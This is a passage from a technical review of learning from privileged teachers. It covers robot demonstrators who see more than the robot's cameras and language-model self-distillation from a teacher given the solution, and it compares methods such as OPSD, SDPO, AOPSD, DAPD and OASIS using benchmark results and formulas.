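and it holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest possible return, $H$ the number of steps, $m$ the number of tasks demonstrated and $n$ the number of demonstrations of each. $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\Pi|$ count the available actions and policies. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$ measures how often the demonstrator departs from the best action, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ how often the copy fails to match the recordings. The important quantity is $I$, the mutual information between the task and whatever the demonstrator bases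 actions on. Cutting $I$ to a quarter halves the square-root term, which would otherwise take four times as many tasks.

A blindfold can also increase $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$, because a demonstrator with less information may perform worse. Zisselman and colleagues argue that this error can stay at zero if only eventual success counts, since a player who explores still reaches the cheese. The bound assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to the robot arm. Because it is an upper bound, it also doesn't prove that copies of fully informed experts must generalise badly.

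The learner's images contained everything the ordinary demonstrators saw, so this was not an imitation gap in the usual sense. But a robot trained only on squares and stars may be unable to tell from an image how to turn an elliptical peg. That information is then effectively hidden from the robot, and an expert who never had to search doesn't show it what to do without the information.

### Restricting the operator to the robot's view

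Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, tested the effect of the operator's view using small wheeled robots that push blocks into a hole. Each robot has one front camera and cannot communicate with the others. The operator first drove a robot while watching the whole workspace, then collected a second dataset while seeing only the live image from the robot's camera. Each dataset covered about an hour of driving.

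Every policy tested did substantially better when trained on the camera-only demonstrations, even though an operator with a narrow view may make choices that look poor from above. Tripling the direct-view data helped in crowded workspaces when the other robots had stood still during data collection, but helped much less when they had been moving. Each score averages only three runs, but the comparison suggests checking the operator's view before collecting more data.

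Even small differences in what the operator sees can affect how often they succeed. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) changed how the robot's hand appeared on the screen during a simulated task of putting a mug in a box. Novices who saw the hand as a set of points, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, while those who saw its real shape succeeded in 320.

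Yet the demonstrations with highlighted fingers gave the lowest success rate of the three novice sets (46.3%) when the policy used a depth camera, and the highest (57.3%) when the policy received the positions of the same points on the hand. The two policies also had different network designs, so the change in inputs may not explain the whole difference.

### Recording where people look

A robot with a movable camera can learn to look around by copying a person's head movements. In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera on a robot arm that served as a neck. The operator saw the scene through this camera using a headset, and so had to move the camera to find a hidden object. The tasks were to take an object out of a bag, move a cup between cluttered shelves, and put a lime in a pot before setting the pot on a trivet.

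On average, the resulting policy succeeded 45 percentage points more often than a policy with a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras. All the cameras had recorded the same demonstrations, so the second policy was copying an operator who had a better view than it did. Adding the wrist cameras to the moving one lowered success by 18 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the moving camera already showed everything the operator had used, and that the extra images mostly gave the network more to overfit to.

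The policy acts only on its current camera image and the current positions of its neck, arms and grippers, so it has no record of where it has already looked. *EgoMI* (2025), which also records human head movements, adds a memory to its policy.

*ActiveUMI* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined hand-held grippers with a headset that recorded the wearer's head movements. The robot used a third arm to move its head camera. The table gives average success over five tasks, with ten trials each.

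| Robot's cameras | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist cameras only | 26% | 6% |
| Wrist cameras and a fixed head camera | 42% | 16% |
| Movable head camera | 70% | 56% |

Some of this improvement may come from more consistent images rather than from better choices about where to look. People move their heads while demonstrating, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that a movable camera lets the policy compensate for that movement instead of treating it as noise. Even a movable camera may not match the person's view exactly. When the robot cannot reproduce a head or wrist position, *Pixel-UMI* (2026) masks camera images in training according to the size of the error. *Observer-Actor* (2025) calculates a good viewpoint for the camera instead of copying where a person looks.

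Eye trackers can also record which part of an image the operator is looking at. *GazeAct* (2026) used this gaze data in training to direct a policy's attention and raised success on a real robot from 48.1% to 58.6%. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) draws a crosshair where the operator looked, and uses a predicted gaze point instead at deployment.

The way people demonstrate affects where they look. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, found that people using their own hands mostly watched the object or its destination. When people used leader arms to control a separate robot, they spent more time watching the gripper. The researchers then trained robot policies with gaze data from each kind of demonstration. In a scene with distracting objects, the robot picked up a fork in 69% of trials with gaze data from bare-handed demonstrations, 19%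 without gaze data and 0% with gaze data from remote control. Each figure comes from 16 trials.

Gaze data can show which part of an image mattered to the operator, but it can't reveal an object that the camera never captured. Capturing the object requires moving the camera or the robot.

### The cost of matched views

Working through a robot's cameras is slow and tiring. In the Maniformer team's tests, operators wearing headsets reported discomfort after about 19 minutes on average, compared with 62 minutes for an ordinary screen. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds increased the time they needed to reach a 2 cm target from about 13 to 26 seconds.

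Robots also copy the resulting clumsiness. Maniformer reports that when 80% of the demonstrations contained unnecessary pauses and detours, the policy kept about 90% of the extra distance and took 29% longer to finish. Engineers therefore have to remove accidental detours but keep the movements people make to get a better view.

Collecting demonstrations is faster with a hand-held gripper than by remote control. *FOMI* (2026) collected 17.8 demonstrations in ten minutes with its hand-held device and 8.4 by remote control. But policies trained on 25 demonstrations per task succeeded 70.5% of the time with remote-control data and 42.0% with hand-held data. In the half hour or so needed to collect 25 demonstrations by remote control, the hand-held device produces about 53, but policies trained on 50 hand-held demonstrations still succeeded only 59.1% of the time. *FOMI* suggests that differences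 in both images and movement may explain the lower success rates, so the results don't isolate the effect of missing information.

Engineers can also combine the two. Zeng and colleagues raised the success rate for folding shirts from 80% to 95% by making remote-controlled demonstrations 1% of their training data.

Letting the operator see the scene directly makes sense when the robot's cameras show everything that affects the operator's decisions. When a decision depends on something the cameras don't show, a slower demonstration that includes the search for it is more useful, because additional fast demonstrations only repeat a choice that the camera images don't explain.

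### Remedies that need a different kind of expert

Most of the software remedies for privileged experts need something a human demonstrator can't provide. A2D and GPO adjust the expert's network. ADVISOR, COSIL and TGRL, like DAgger, need the expert's advice throughout the learner's own attempts. A person could label some of these situations, but an operator who can see the mug would still say "reach left" without explaining why. Asymmetric advantage-weighted regression can learn from fixed recordings, but it can't favour searching if nobody searched in them.

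Unlike a fixed program, a person can follow new instructions. *CIVIL* (2025) asks human teachers to indicate which features of a scene influenced their decisions. The Maniformer team's operators only had to look before choosing an arm. The team also recommends checking the data by having an operator control the robot remotely through its cameras. If the operator can't tell what to do next, the recorded images don't explain the decision made at that point.

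## Why can a language model get worse when its teacher has seen the answer?

A language model can learn from a privileged teacher that is a copy of itself with the solution in its prompt. Some models trained this way get better at mathematics, but others get markedly worse. The main suspected cause is that a teacher with the answer has no need to hesitate, check its work or try another approach, so the student loses these habits even though it still has to solve problems without the answer.

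### From explained answers to self-distillation

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind. The model tries to solve each problem step by step. When it gets one wrong, engineers give it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then train the model on its successful solutions and these explanations, and repeat the process. The model must already be able to reason a little, and GPT-2 was too weak even for arithmetic. The method also struggles with yes-or-no questions, because poor reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck.

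STaR resembles behaviour cloning, since the model copies finished texts, some of which it wrote with the answer in view. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced, is closer to DAgger. Each round has three steps:

1. The student receives a problem $x$ and writes an attempt $\hat y$, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
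2. The teacher receives the problem, a reference solution $y^*$ and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. Instead, it goes through the student's attempt and gives a probability for every possible next token at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss for one attempt is

$$\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x,\hat y_{<n})\big),$$

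where $\hat y_{<n}$ is the attempt up to position $n$. Suppose that the next token should be "12". The student gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and "14" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The loss at this position is 0.33, and training makes "12" more likely. Every token gets its own correction, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives a single reward for the whole attempt.

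Zhao and colleagues keep the teacher's weights frozen, which makes training more stable. They also cap how much any one vocabulary item can add to the loss, because differences in style words otherwise outweigh differences in mathematical content.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Its teacher receives a correct attempt the student has already made at the same problem, or feedback such as a program's error message. In one example, the student wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that it should leave out $n$. With this feedback in its prompt, the model gave lower probabilities to the few tokens responsible for the mistake. SDPO's teacher changes during training, but more slowly than the student.

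| | OPSD | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's extra information | A reference solution | Feedback, or a correct attempt by the student |
| Teacher's weights | Frozen | Slowly follow the student's |
| Divergence | KL with the teacher's distribution first | Jensen–Shannon, a symmetric relative of KL |

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues tested OPSD on problems from mathematics competitions. With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME25) rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 training steps, then fell to 41.1% by step 100. When they reversed the arguments of the KL divergence, accuracy reached only 37.5% at step 50 and fell to 35.0% by step 100.

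The rise from 36.7% to 43.9% amounts to about two extra problems, because the examination has only 30. The 43.9% is also the best result from several checkpoints, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* warns that choosing the best checkpoint can inflate such scores. The average over three competitions is somewhat firmer evidence. With OPSD it rose from 37.1% to 42.5% by step 100, whereas GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 37.7% at its best. GRPO favours attempts that score above the average for the same problem. It used eight attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, while OPSD used one attempt of 1,024 tokens.

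SDPO also did well at first. Hübotter and colleagues report that it reached 70.2% overall accuracy on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. On a set of programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%.

### Advice the student cannot use

The averaging result for privileged experts also applies to tokens. Hossain and colleagues show that, without the cap on the loss, the best student gives each token the teacher's probability averaged over the solutions that are possible given what the student sees. Training cannot remove the remaining mismatch between student and teacher, which they call the *privileged imitation gap*.

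To measure how much the solution helps, they cut off the student's attempts at various points and let the model continue with or without the solution. On attempts that had originally failed, Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. With an unrelated solution it succeeded 32% of the time, so the solution's content mattered, not just the longer prompt. On attempts that had originally succeeded, it reached the right answer 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. But about 72% of the attempts used in training never reached a correct answer, so most of the teaching took place where the teacher relied heavily on a solution the student couldn't see.

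However, a hidden solution differs somewhat from a pedestrian hidden behind a van, because the problem determines its answer. A perfect reasoner could therefore work out what the teacher has been told, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, but the student can't do so reliably. A more capable student should lose less, and the two recovery rates for failed attempts were closer with the 4-billion-parameter model, at 67% and 50%.

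In the matching-bits example from *PAST*, the student cannot recover the hidden information by reasoning. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt and recommends it at every position. If the student writes 0, 1, 1, the teacher recommends 1 throughout, but following that advice after the opening 0 is certain to fail. If the attempt is 0, 1, 0, the teacher recommends 0 instead. The student cannot tell these cases apart after the opening 0, so the conflicting recommendations cancel out. The loss at each position is 0.69 nats, all of it in the fixed part that no student can reduce. The teacher always succeeds on its own, while the student still succeeds only a quarter of the time.

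A teacher's own success rate is therefore a poor measure of its advice. *PAST* proves that averaging leaves only the advice's average effect on success when the student takes the recommended token and then continues alone. In a related test, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) started from points where a model's reasoning had gone wrong and compared continuations chosen by the student with those chosen by the privileged teacher. The teacher's choices raised success from 57.4% to 63.1% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Success changed from 73.7% to 74.3% with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 80.5% to 79.3% with the 8-billion-parameter model, but neither difference was reliable.

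OPSD's benefit may shrink in the same way as models get larger. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, it raised average accuracy by 3.05 points for the smallest model, 1.98 for the middle one and 0.14 for the largest. But Zhao and colleagues had earlier found a gain of 3.0 points for the largest model at its best checkpoint, so the 0.14-point gain may partly reflect the training settings.

### Reasoning without doubt

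If a student learned nothing from its teacher, it would stay as good as it was. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why some students get worse by studying how seeing a solution changes the way a model reasons. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a *thinking model*, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They chose 100 problems that the model usually got wrong and counted ten words in its reasoning that tend to signal uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

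| What the model received | Correct | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of the solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response it had written with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model was given the full solution, its responses were one-seventh as long and used uncertainty words about a third as often per token. It could follow reasoning that already worked, so exploring was of little use.

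Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on 800 correct responses, written either with access to the full solution or without any help. They tested the fine-tuned models without giving them solutions.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| Unguided responses | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| Solution-guided responses | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

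Every training response was correct, so wrong answers can't explain the collapse. But the guided responses were much shorter, about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the collapse came from the loss of doubt or the loss of working.

Training on the student's own attempts did not solve the problem. In the same model, SDPO with the full solution reduced AIME24 accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. In thinking mode, accuracy fell by 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12.1% for Qwen3-8B. Leaving the reasoning out of the teacher's solution reduced the damage, but the DeepSeek model still finished below its starting point. Letting the teacher change slowly with the student increased the damage, probably because the teacher took on the student's growing confidence. When Kim and colleagues asked the teacher to express as much uncertainty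 as possible, its uncertainty words rose only from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, and the student still got worse.

To test whether the words themselves matter, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO but penalised all ten uncertainty words, even in correct answers. Its responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. They regard this as causal evidence and suggest that the effect was smaller because the list misses many ways of expressing doubt. The result shows that discouraging these words can reduce accuracy even without a privileged teacher. But because the penalty also shortened the responses, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the model having less space to reason.

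For example, one problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The first condition makes the digits in each column add up to 9, and the second makes the top row add up to 8, which leaves 45 grids. The SDPO-trained model derived both facts but left out the second when it counted, and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It checked only the example grid from the question, which couldn't reveal the mistake. The GRPO-trained model kept rechecking the conditions and answered 45.

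### Longer thinking brings less benefit

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that OPSD lowered the average accuracy of all five thinking models they tested, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The largest loss was 17% of the model's original accuracy. They then varied the teacher of Qwen3-1.7B to find out whether the solution was to blame:

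| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2% |
| Larger model, problem only | 39.2% |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger model helped the student when both had the same information, but hurt it when the larger model also had the solution. All the training attempts had the same 4,096-token limit, so short attempts can't be the whole explanation.

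The damage appeared mainly when the models could write long responses. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, OPSD students did as well as the original models or better, because they reached an answer sooner. With 32,000 tokens or more, the original models kept improving and the students matched them or fell behind. A teacher that had only the final answer did less harm than one with the full solution. The teachers' own responses were also short, but they remained accurate because the teachers could rely on the solution.

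Kaur and colleagues also counted *forks*, positions where the most likely next token has a probability below 0.25, so the reasoning could go several ways. Giving a thinking model the full solution cut the median share of positions that were forks from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In an instruction-tuned model, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, the share stayed near 6%. At forks where the student had written a word that signals reconsideration, ordinary distillation encouraged that word, but distillation from a teacher with the solution discouraged it.

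These findings seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who improved the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, but with only the teacher in thinking mode during training. When Kim and colleagues repeated this setup, the student improved at first and then declined. With both models in thinking mode, it declined throughout. Hossain and colleagues traced 55% of the divergence between teacher and student to the thinking-mode format and only about 30% to the content of the solution. Part of OPSD's early gain may therefore come from copying the teacher's lengthy thinking rather than from the teacher's access to the answer.

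### Why the answer discourages "wait"

*One Symptom, Three Levers* describes an explanation by Shen and colleagues (2026) based on *pointwise mutual information*, a measure of how strongly two particular events go together. If the teacher and student are the same model, the teacher's correction to a token $v$ is

$$\log\frac{p(v \mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<n})}{p(v \mid x,\hat y_{<n})} = \log\frac{p(y^* \mid x,\hat y_{<n},v)}{p(y^* \mid x,\hat y_{<n})}.$$

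The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, provided the model's probabilities are consistent. The right-hand side is positive for tokens that make the reference solution more likely. Tokens that follow from the solution therefore gain probability, while "wait" and "maybe" lose it. For instance, if the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the correction is $\log 0.2 = -1.61$. The correction doesn't depend on whether the doubt would have led the student to find a mistake.

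Kim and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The divergence between teacher and student was larger than average at every form of the ten uncertainty words, and for one form of "Hmm" it was 6.8 times the average. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, nobody has yet tested whether this divergence can predict which kinds of privileged information will do harm.

Averaging the teacher's predictions over possible solutions can't restore the student's lost hesitation. If the teacher gives "wait" probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 under three equally likely solutions, the averaged student gives it 0.02, even if it had good reason to hesitate before. The teacher's next words may differ between solutions, but it rarely stops to check under any of them. Averaging could also explain why Hossain and colleagues found that OPSD made a student's predictions more random during training, while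 Kim and colleagues found that SDPO made them less random. The average is spread out where the teacher's predictions differ between solutions and concentrated where they agree. The two groups also used different divergences and training settings, which may explain the difference instead.

### Is hesitation a way of gathering information?

Writing "wait" is somewhat like pressing the button in Tiger Door, in that it takes time, doesn't directly advance the solution, and is of no use to a teacher who has the answer. A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), suggests that writing it can help the student. The researchers cut off failed attempts, added a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then succeeded, although the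 added words didn't identify the mistake. When the researchers cut an attempt 90% of the way through and let the model continue without the added words, it almost never succeeded.

But the button in Tiger Door reveals a fact that the learner could not otherwise obtain, whereas hesitation only prompts the model to do more work on what it already has. Hesitation is also far less reliable. In the same study, when models began a correction without a visible error, their reasoning was actually wrong only about a quarter of the time on average. Some hesitation is therefore wasted, and GRPO reduced it in Qwen3-8B's thinking mode while accuracy stayed largely stable. The analogy is closer for a model that runs a program or searches for a document, because its action produces an observation.

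### Where self-distillation still helps

Hübotter and colleagues' results are the main evidence that an informed teacher does not necessarily make a language model worse. The table shows the best accuracy reached within five hours of training and uses the better of two versions of GRPO.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: start | GRPO | SDPO | Olmo3-7B: start | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.2% | 74.5% | 80.9% | 22.8% | 57.5% | 80.0% |
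| Physics | 59.2% | 72.7% | 75.6% | 37.7% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 30.8% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 16.2% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 58.9% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 36.7% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 57.5% | 67.7% | 68.5% | 39.3% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO greatly improved both models on every task, although GRPO did better in biology and in one of the tool-use comparisons. SDPO's responses were up to 11 times shorter, so shorter reasoning is not always worse.

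Instruction-tuned models also tend not to get worse, perhaps because their outputs contain less hesitation for the training to remove. Kaur and colleagues trained two of them on Countdown, a number puzzle, and accuracy rose very slightly, from 55.3% to 55.9% in one and from 48.8% to 49.4% in the other. Of the two matching thinking models, one gained more, from 67.9% to 69.5%, and the other lost about a point, so the type of model can't be the only factor.

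Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the variety of problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions come from the same types. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing, though the final tests include hidden cases. The mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the competition problems used for testing are not among them. When the types of problem are familiar, a student can learn a reliable procedure and has less need to reconsider it.

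To test this, the researchers used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, the model quickly reached high scores on the training problems while its responses became up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to lower even the training score. On unseen problems from AIME24 and MATH500, the models trained on the fewest problems lost the most accuracy. Even after training on the full set, the model scored below its starting point on both tests, although its accuracy on the easier AMC23 problems rose from 67% to 73%.

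## How can privileged teachers help language models and agents?

A teacher that has the solution can still help a language model if its advice makes sense to a student without the solution. Researchers have tried to get such advice by changing what they show the teacher, passing on only part of what it recommends, or using its advice only on attempts where the student can follow it. Most of this work is on mathematics, but some of the largest gains come from agents that act over many steps.

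### Solutions, plans and hints

In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of privileged context on 725 competition problems. They measured how many problems Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved in at least one of eight attempts when given each kind. They then used each kind in ordinary on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) and tested the students on AIME25 without the privileged context.

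| Teacher's context | Teacher, 725 problems | Student, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 76.4% | 66% (no training) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

The teacher given the plan solved problems best, but its student was one of the two worst. Some students referred to "the given solution" when they had received only the question. However, the drops on AIME25 amount to only one to three of its 30 problems. In Du and colleagues' main comparison, a student trained with OPSD scored 66.7% on AIME25, the same as the untrained model.

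Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DOPD* that a plan worked better than a full solution, as one might expect, because a plan leaves the working to the student. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, and their student was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 60.4% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 35.4% on LiveBench, a broad test of language models.

| Privileged information | C-Eval | LiveBench |
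|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 39.4% |
| Final answer | 59.5% | 36.7% |
| Steps with the working | 63.1% | 38.9% |
| Steps without the working | 71.3% | 49.8% |
| Short summary of the hints | 65.8% | 43.6% |

Giving the teacher the final answer worked worse than giving it no privileged information, and on C-Eval it left the student below its starting point. Kaur and colleagues had found that a final answer did less harm than a full solution, and in Du and colleagues' test a plan did as much harm as a full solution. These studies used different teachers, tasks and training methods, so they don't establish which kind of context is best.

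Du and colleagues' remedy, AOPSD, adjusts the context to each attempt. They turn every solution into a graph in which the nodes are intermediate results and the arrows run from each result to those that depend on it. After the student's attempt, the model judges which results $R$ the attempt has established. The teacher then receives those results and the ones that follow directly from them:

$$R \cup \{v \notin R : \text{all prerequisites of } v \text{ are in } R\}.$$

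In the digit-grid problem that the SDPO-trained model got wrong, suppose the student has worked out that the digits in each column add up to 9. The teacher is also told that the top row adds up to 8, but not that the answer is 45, so its advice is about the student's next step.

Showing the teacher this part of the graph instead of all of it, with the rest of OPSD unchanged, raised the average score on three competitions from 62.2% to 68.9%, about six more problems out of 90. The full graph did no better than an ordinary written solution, so the improvement came from withholding later steps, not from the graph format.

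### Passing on part of the advice

Another approach is to give the teacher the full solution but weaken its influence. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, uses two copies of the model as teachers. One has the full solution, and the other has only the first half of the reasoning, without the answer. The student's target starts from the half-informed teacher's probabilities and moves part of the way towards those of the fully informed one:

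$$\log q_\lambda = \log q_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}} - \log q_{\text{half}}) - C,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\lambda = 0$ the student copies the half-informed teacher, and at $\lambda = 1$ the fully informed one. Suppose that the student could either continue its working or jump to the answer. The half-informed teacher gives continuing a probability of 0.9 and the fully informed teacher gives it 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the target gives it 0.51.

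Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and tested it on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and medicine. The model averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.9% after copying the fully informed teacher, 65.2% after copying the half-informed one and 58.2% before training. The 70.3% average is probably slightly inflated, because the two mathematics scores match the best results from different values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ for both, the MATH500 score would be 71.6% instead of 74.6%, hardly better than the 71.0% from copying the fully informed teacher.

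The method also reduced the average number of responses per checkpoint that relied on an unseen solution from 13.0 to 7.5. The problem remained at the end of training, when the counts were 23 and 18, respectively.

Yu and colleagues try to separate the teacher's skill from its information. Their method, DOPD, gives the same hints $p$ to the larger teacher and to a copy of the student, and compares the probabilities that the two assign to each token the student wrote:

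$$A_n = \big|\log \pi_T(y_n \mid x,p,y_{<n}) - \log \pi_S(y_n \mid x,p,y_{<n})\big|.$$

If the teacher gives a token 0.9 and the student's copy gives it 0.3 with the same hints, the gap is 1.10, and the teacher probably has a skill that the student lacks. If both give it 0.9 but the student without hints gives it 0.2, the gap is zero, and only the hints were missing. The training then depends on whether the gap is above or below average:

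| Gap | Probability of the token | Student learns from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Higher for the teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Large | Higher for the student's copy | Student's copy with hints | 0.6 |
| Small | High for both | Teacher | 0.6 |
| Small | Low for both | Student's copy with hints | 0.3 |

DOPD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on eight benchmarks from 39.1% to 51.4%, close to the teacher's 52.8%. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher without hints reached 43.9%. The gap seems to identify useful tokens. When Yu and colleagues ran ordinary distillation without the fifth of tokens that had the largest gaps, the student had made only about half the usual gain by step 100. Leaving out a random fifth made little difference.

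But the gap only determines which model teaches each token and how. Both models have the hints, so the target can still contain advice the student can't follow. The gap also requires a stronger teacher, because it is zero for every token if the teacher and student start as the same model.

Du and colleagues also examined individual tokens and found that 3% of them accounted for 52% of the disagreement between teacher and student. To investigate the strongest disagreements, they let the teacher continue the text from those points for up to 16 tokens. The continuations contained 507 explicit references to the hidden solution and 64 recognisable signs of a correction, such as "an error". The count of corrections misses any that the teacher made without announcing them.

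AOPSD uses such continuations to set the strength of training. If $L$ is the student's average surprise at the teacher's next few tokens, the weight is

$$w = \frac{L}{\beta}\,e^{\,1-L/\beta}.$$

The weight is largest when the student's surprise $L$ equals $\beta$, and it falls towards zero for continuations that the student was already likely to write and for those it was very unlikely to write. In a check of about 15,000 continuations, 91% of those with a surprise of 4 or more relied on the hidden solution. When the teacher favours the student's token, $\beta$ is 1 and these continuations get a weight of 0.20 or less. When the teacher disfavours the token, $\beta$ is 2.5 and a continuation with a surprise of 4 still gets a weight of 0.88, so the filter is much weaker in that case.

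### Is the missing information itself to blame?

In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether OPSD does harm because the teacher has information the student lacks. They counted "wrong claims", in which a model asserts an answer without support and argues as if it already knew it. In one case, a student gave up on a geometry problem and wrote that it recalled the answer was probably 36/7. During OPSD training, wrong claims rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 responses, averaged over five sizes of Qwen3. Average accuracy on three competitions fell from 59.6% to 53.2%.

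The researchers then left the teacher unchanged, with the reference solution in its prompt, but added the student's own complete attempt to the student's prompt. Both prompts therefore contained a full answer while the models predicted the tokens of the attempt. Late in training, this version made 45% fewer wrong claims than OPSD and scored 6.2 points higher. Its accuracy was roughly what the models had before training, so the change prevented the damage without teaching them much.

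Wu and colleagues conclude that the difference in information is the root cause. The experiment supports this, but putting the whole attempt in the student's prompt also lets the student predict the next token by copying. The training adjusts the predictions the student makes when it has the attempt, rather than those it makes from the problem alone. Its normal behaviour may have survived because the training hardly affected it.

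Their full method, DAPD, adds two losses to the OPSD loss. One is the loss from the experiment. The other trains the model to predict its attempt the same way whether or not the attempt is in its prompt. DAPD also applies all three losses with the roles of the attempt and the reference solution swapped.

DAPD raised Qwen3-4B's average score on six benchmarks from 54.5% to 57.3%, while OPSD raised it to 55.3%. DOPD lowered it to 53.5%, although Yu and colleagues had designed that method for a larger teacher. DAPD's advantage was clearer in larger models. On the three competitions, OPSD's gain fell from 5.2 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.3 or less with models of 8 billion parameters or more, while DAPD still gained 3.1 points with the 32-billion-parameter model.

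DAPD can also work without a written solution. Wu and colleagues replaced the solution with one of the student's own attempts that had a correct final answer. This version's best score with the 4-billion-parameter model was 66.1%, compared with 65.3% with written solutions.

### Teaching on successes or on failures

Hossain and colleagues also do without written solutions, in a method called OASIS. They had found that the teacher relies heavily on the solution when the student's attempt is failing and hardly at all when it is succeeding. OASIS therefore teaches almost entirely on successful attempts:

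1. The student makes eight attempts at each problem.
2. A checker compares their final answers with the correct one, and OASIS keeps the shortest correct attempt. If there is none, it skips the problem.
3. The teacher receives a different attempt at the same problem, usually an unsuccessful one, and gives its token probabilities along the correct attempt. The student trains to match them.

The table shows the average gain over the untrained model on three competitions, in percentage points.

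| Model | GRPO | OPSD | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.60 | 3.05 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 1.98 | 3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.23 | 0.14 | 3.19 |

GRPO, the reinforcement learning baseline, used the same answer checker, so the checker alone doesn't explain the gain. But OASIS needs many more attempts than OPSD. When OPSD trained for longer, on twice as many problems, it still used only a quarter as many attempts as OASIS. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it reached 63.6%, close to OASIS's 63.7%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, OASIS still led by one point.

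OASIS avoids the imitation gap largely by giving up the teacher's privilege. On correct attempts, the teacher's predictions were nearly the same whether its prompt contained the reference solution, a failed attempt or an empty space.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) describes gated hindsight distillation, a method that trains agents to operate phone apps and follows the opposite rule. The teacher has the next screenshot, and it teaches only when the student chooses a wrong action and the teacher recovers the right one. Both rules can make sense, because a screenshot may point to a button the student could have chosen from the current screen, whereas a mathematical solution may contain a long chain of reasoning that the student can't yet produce.

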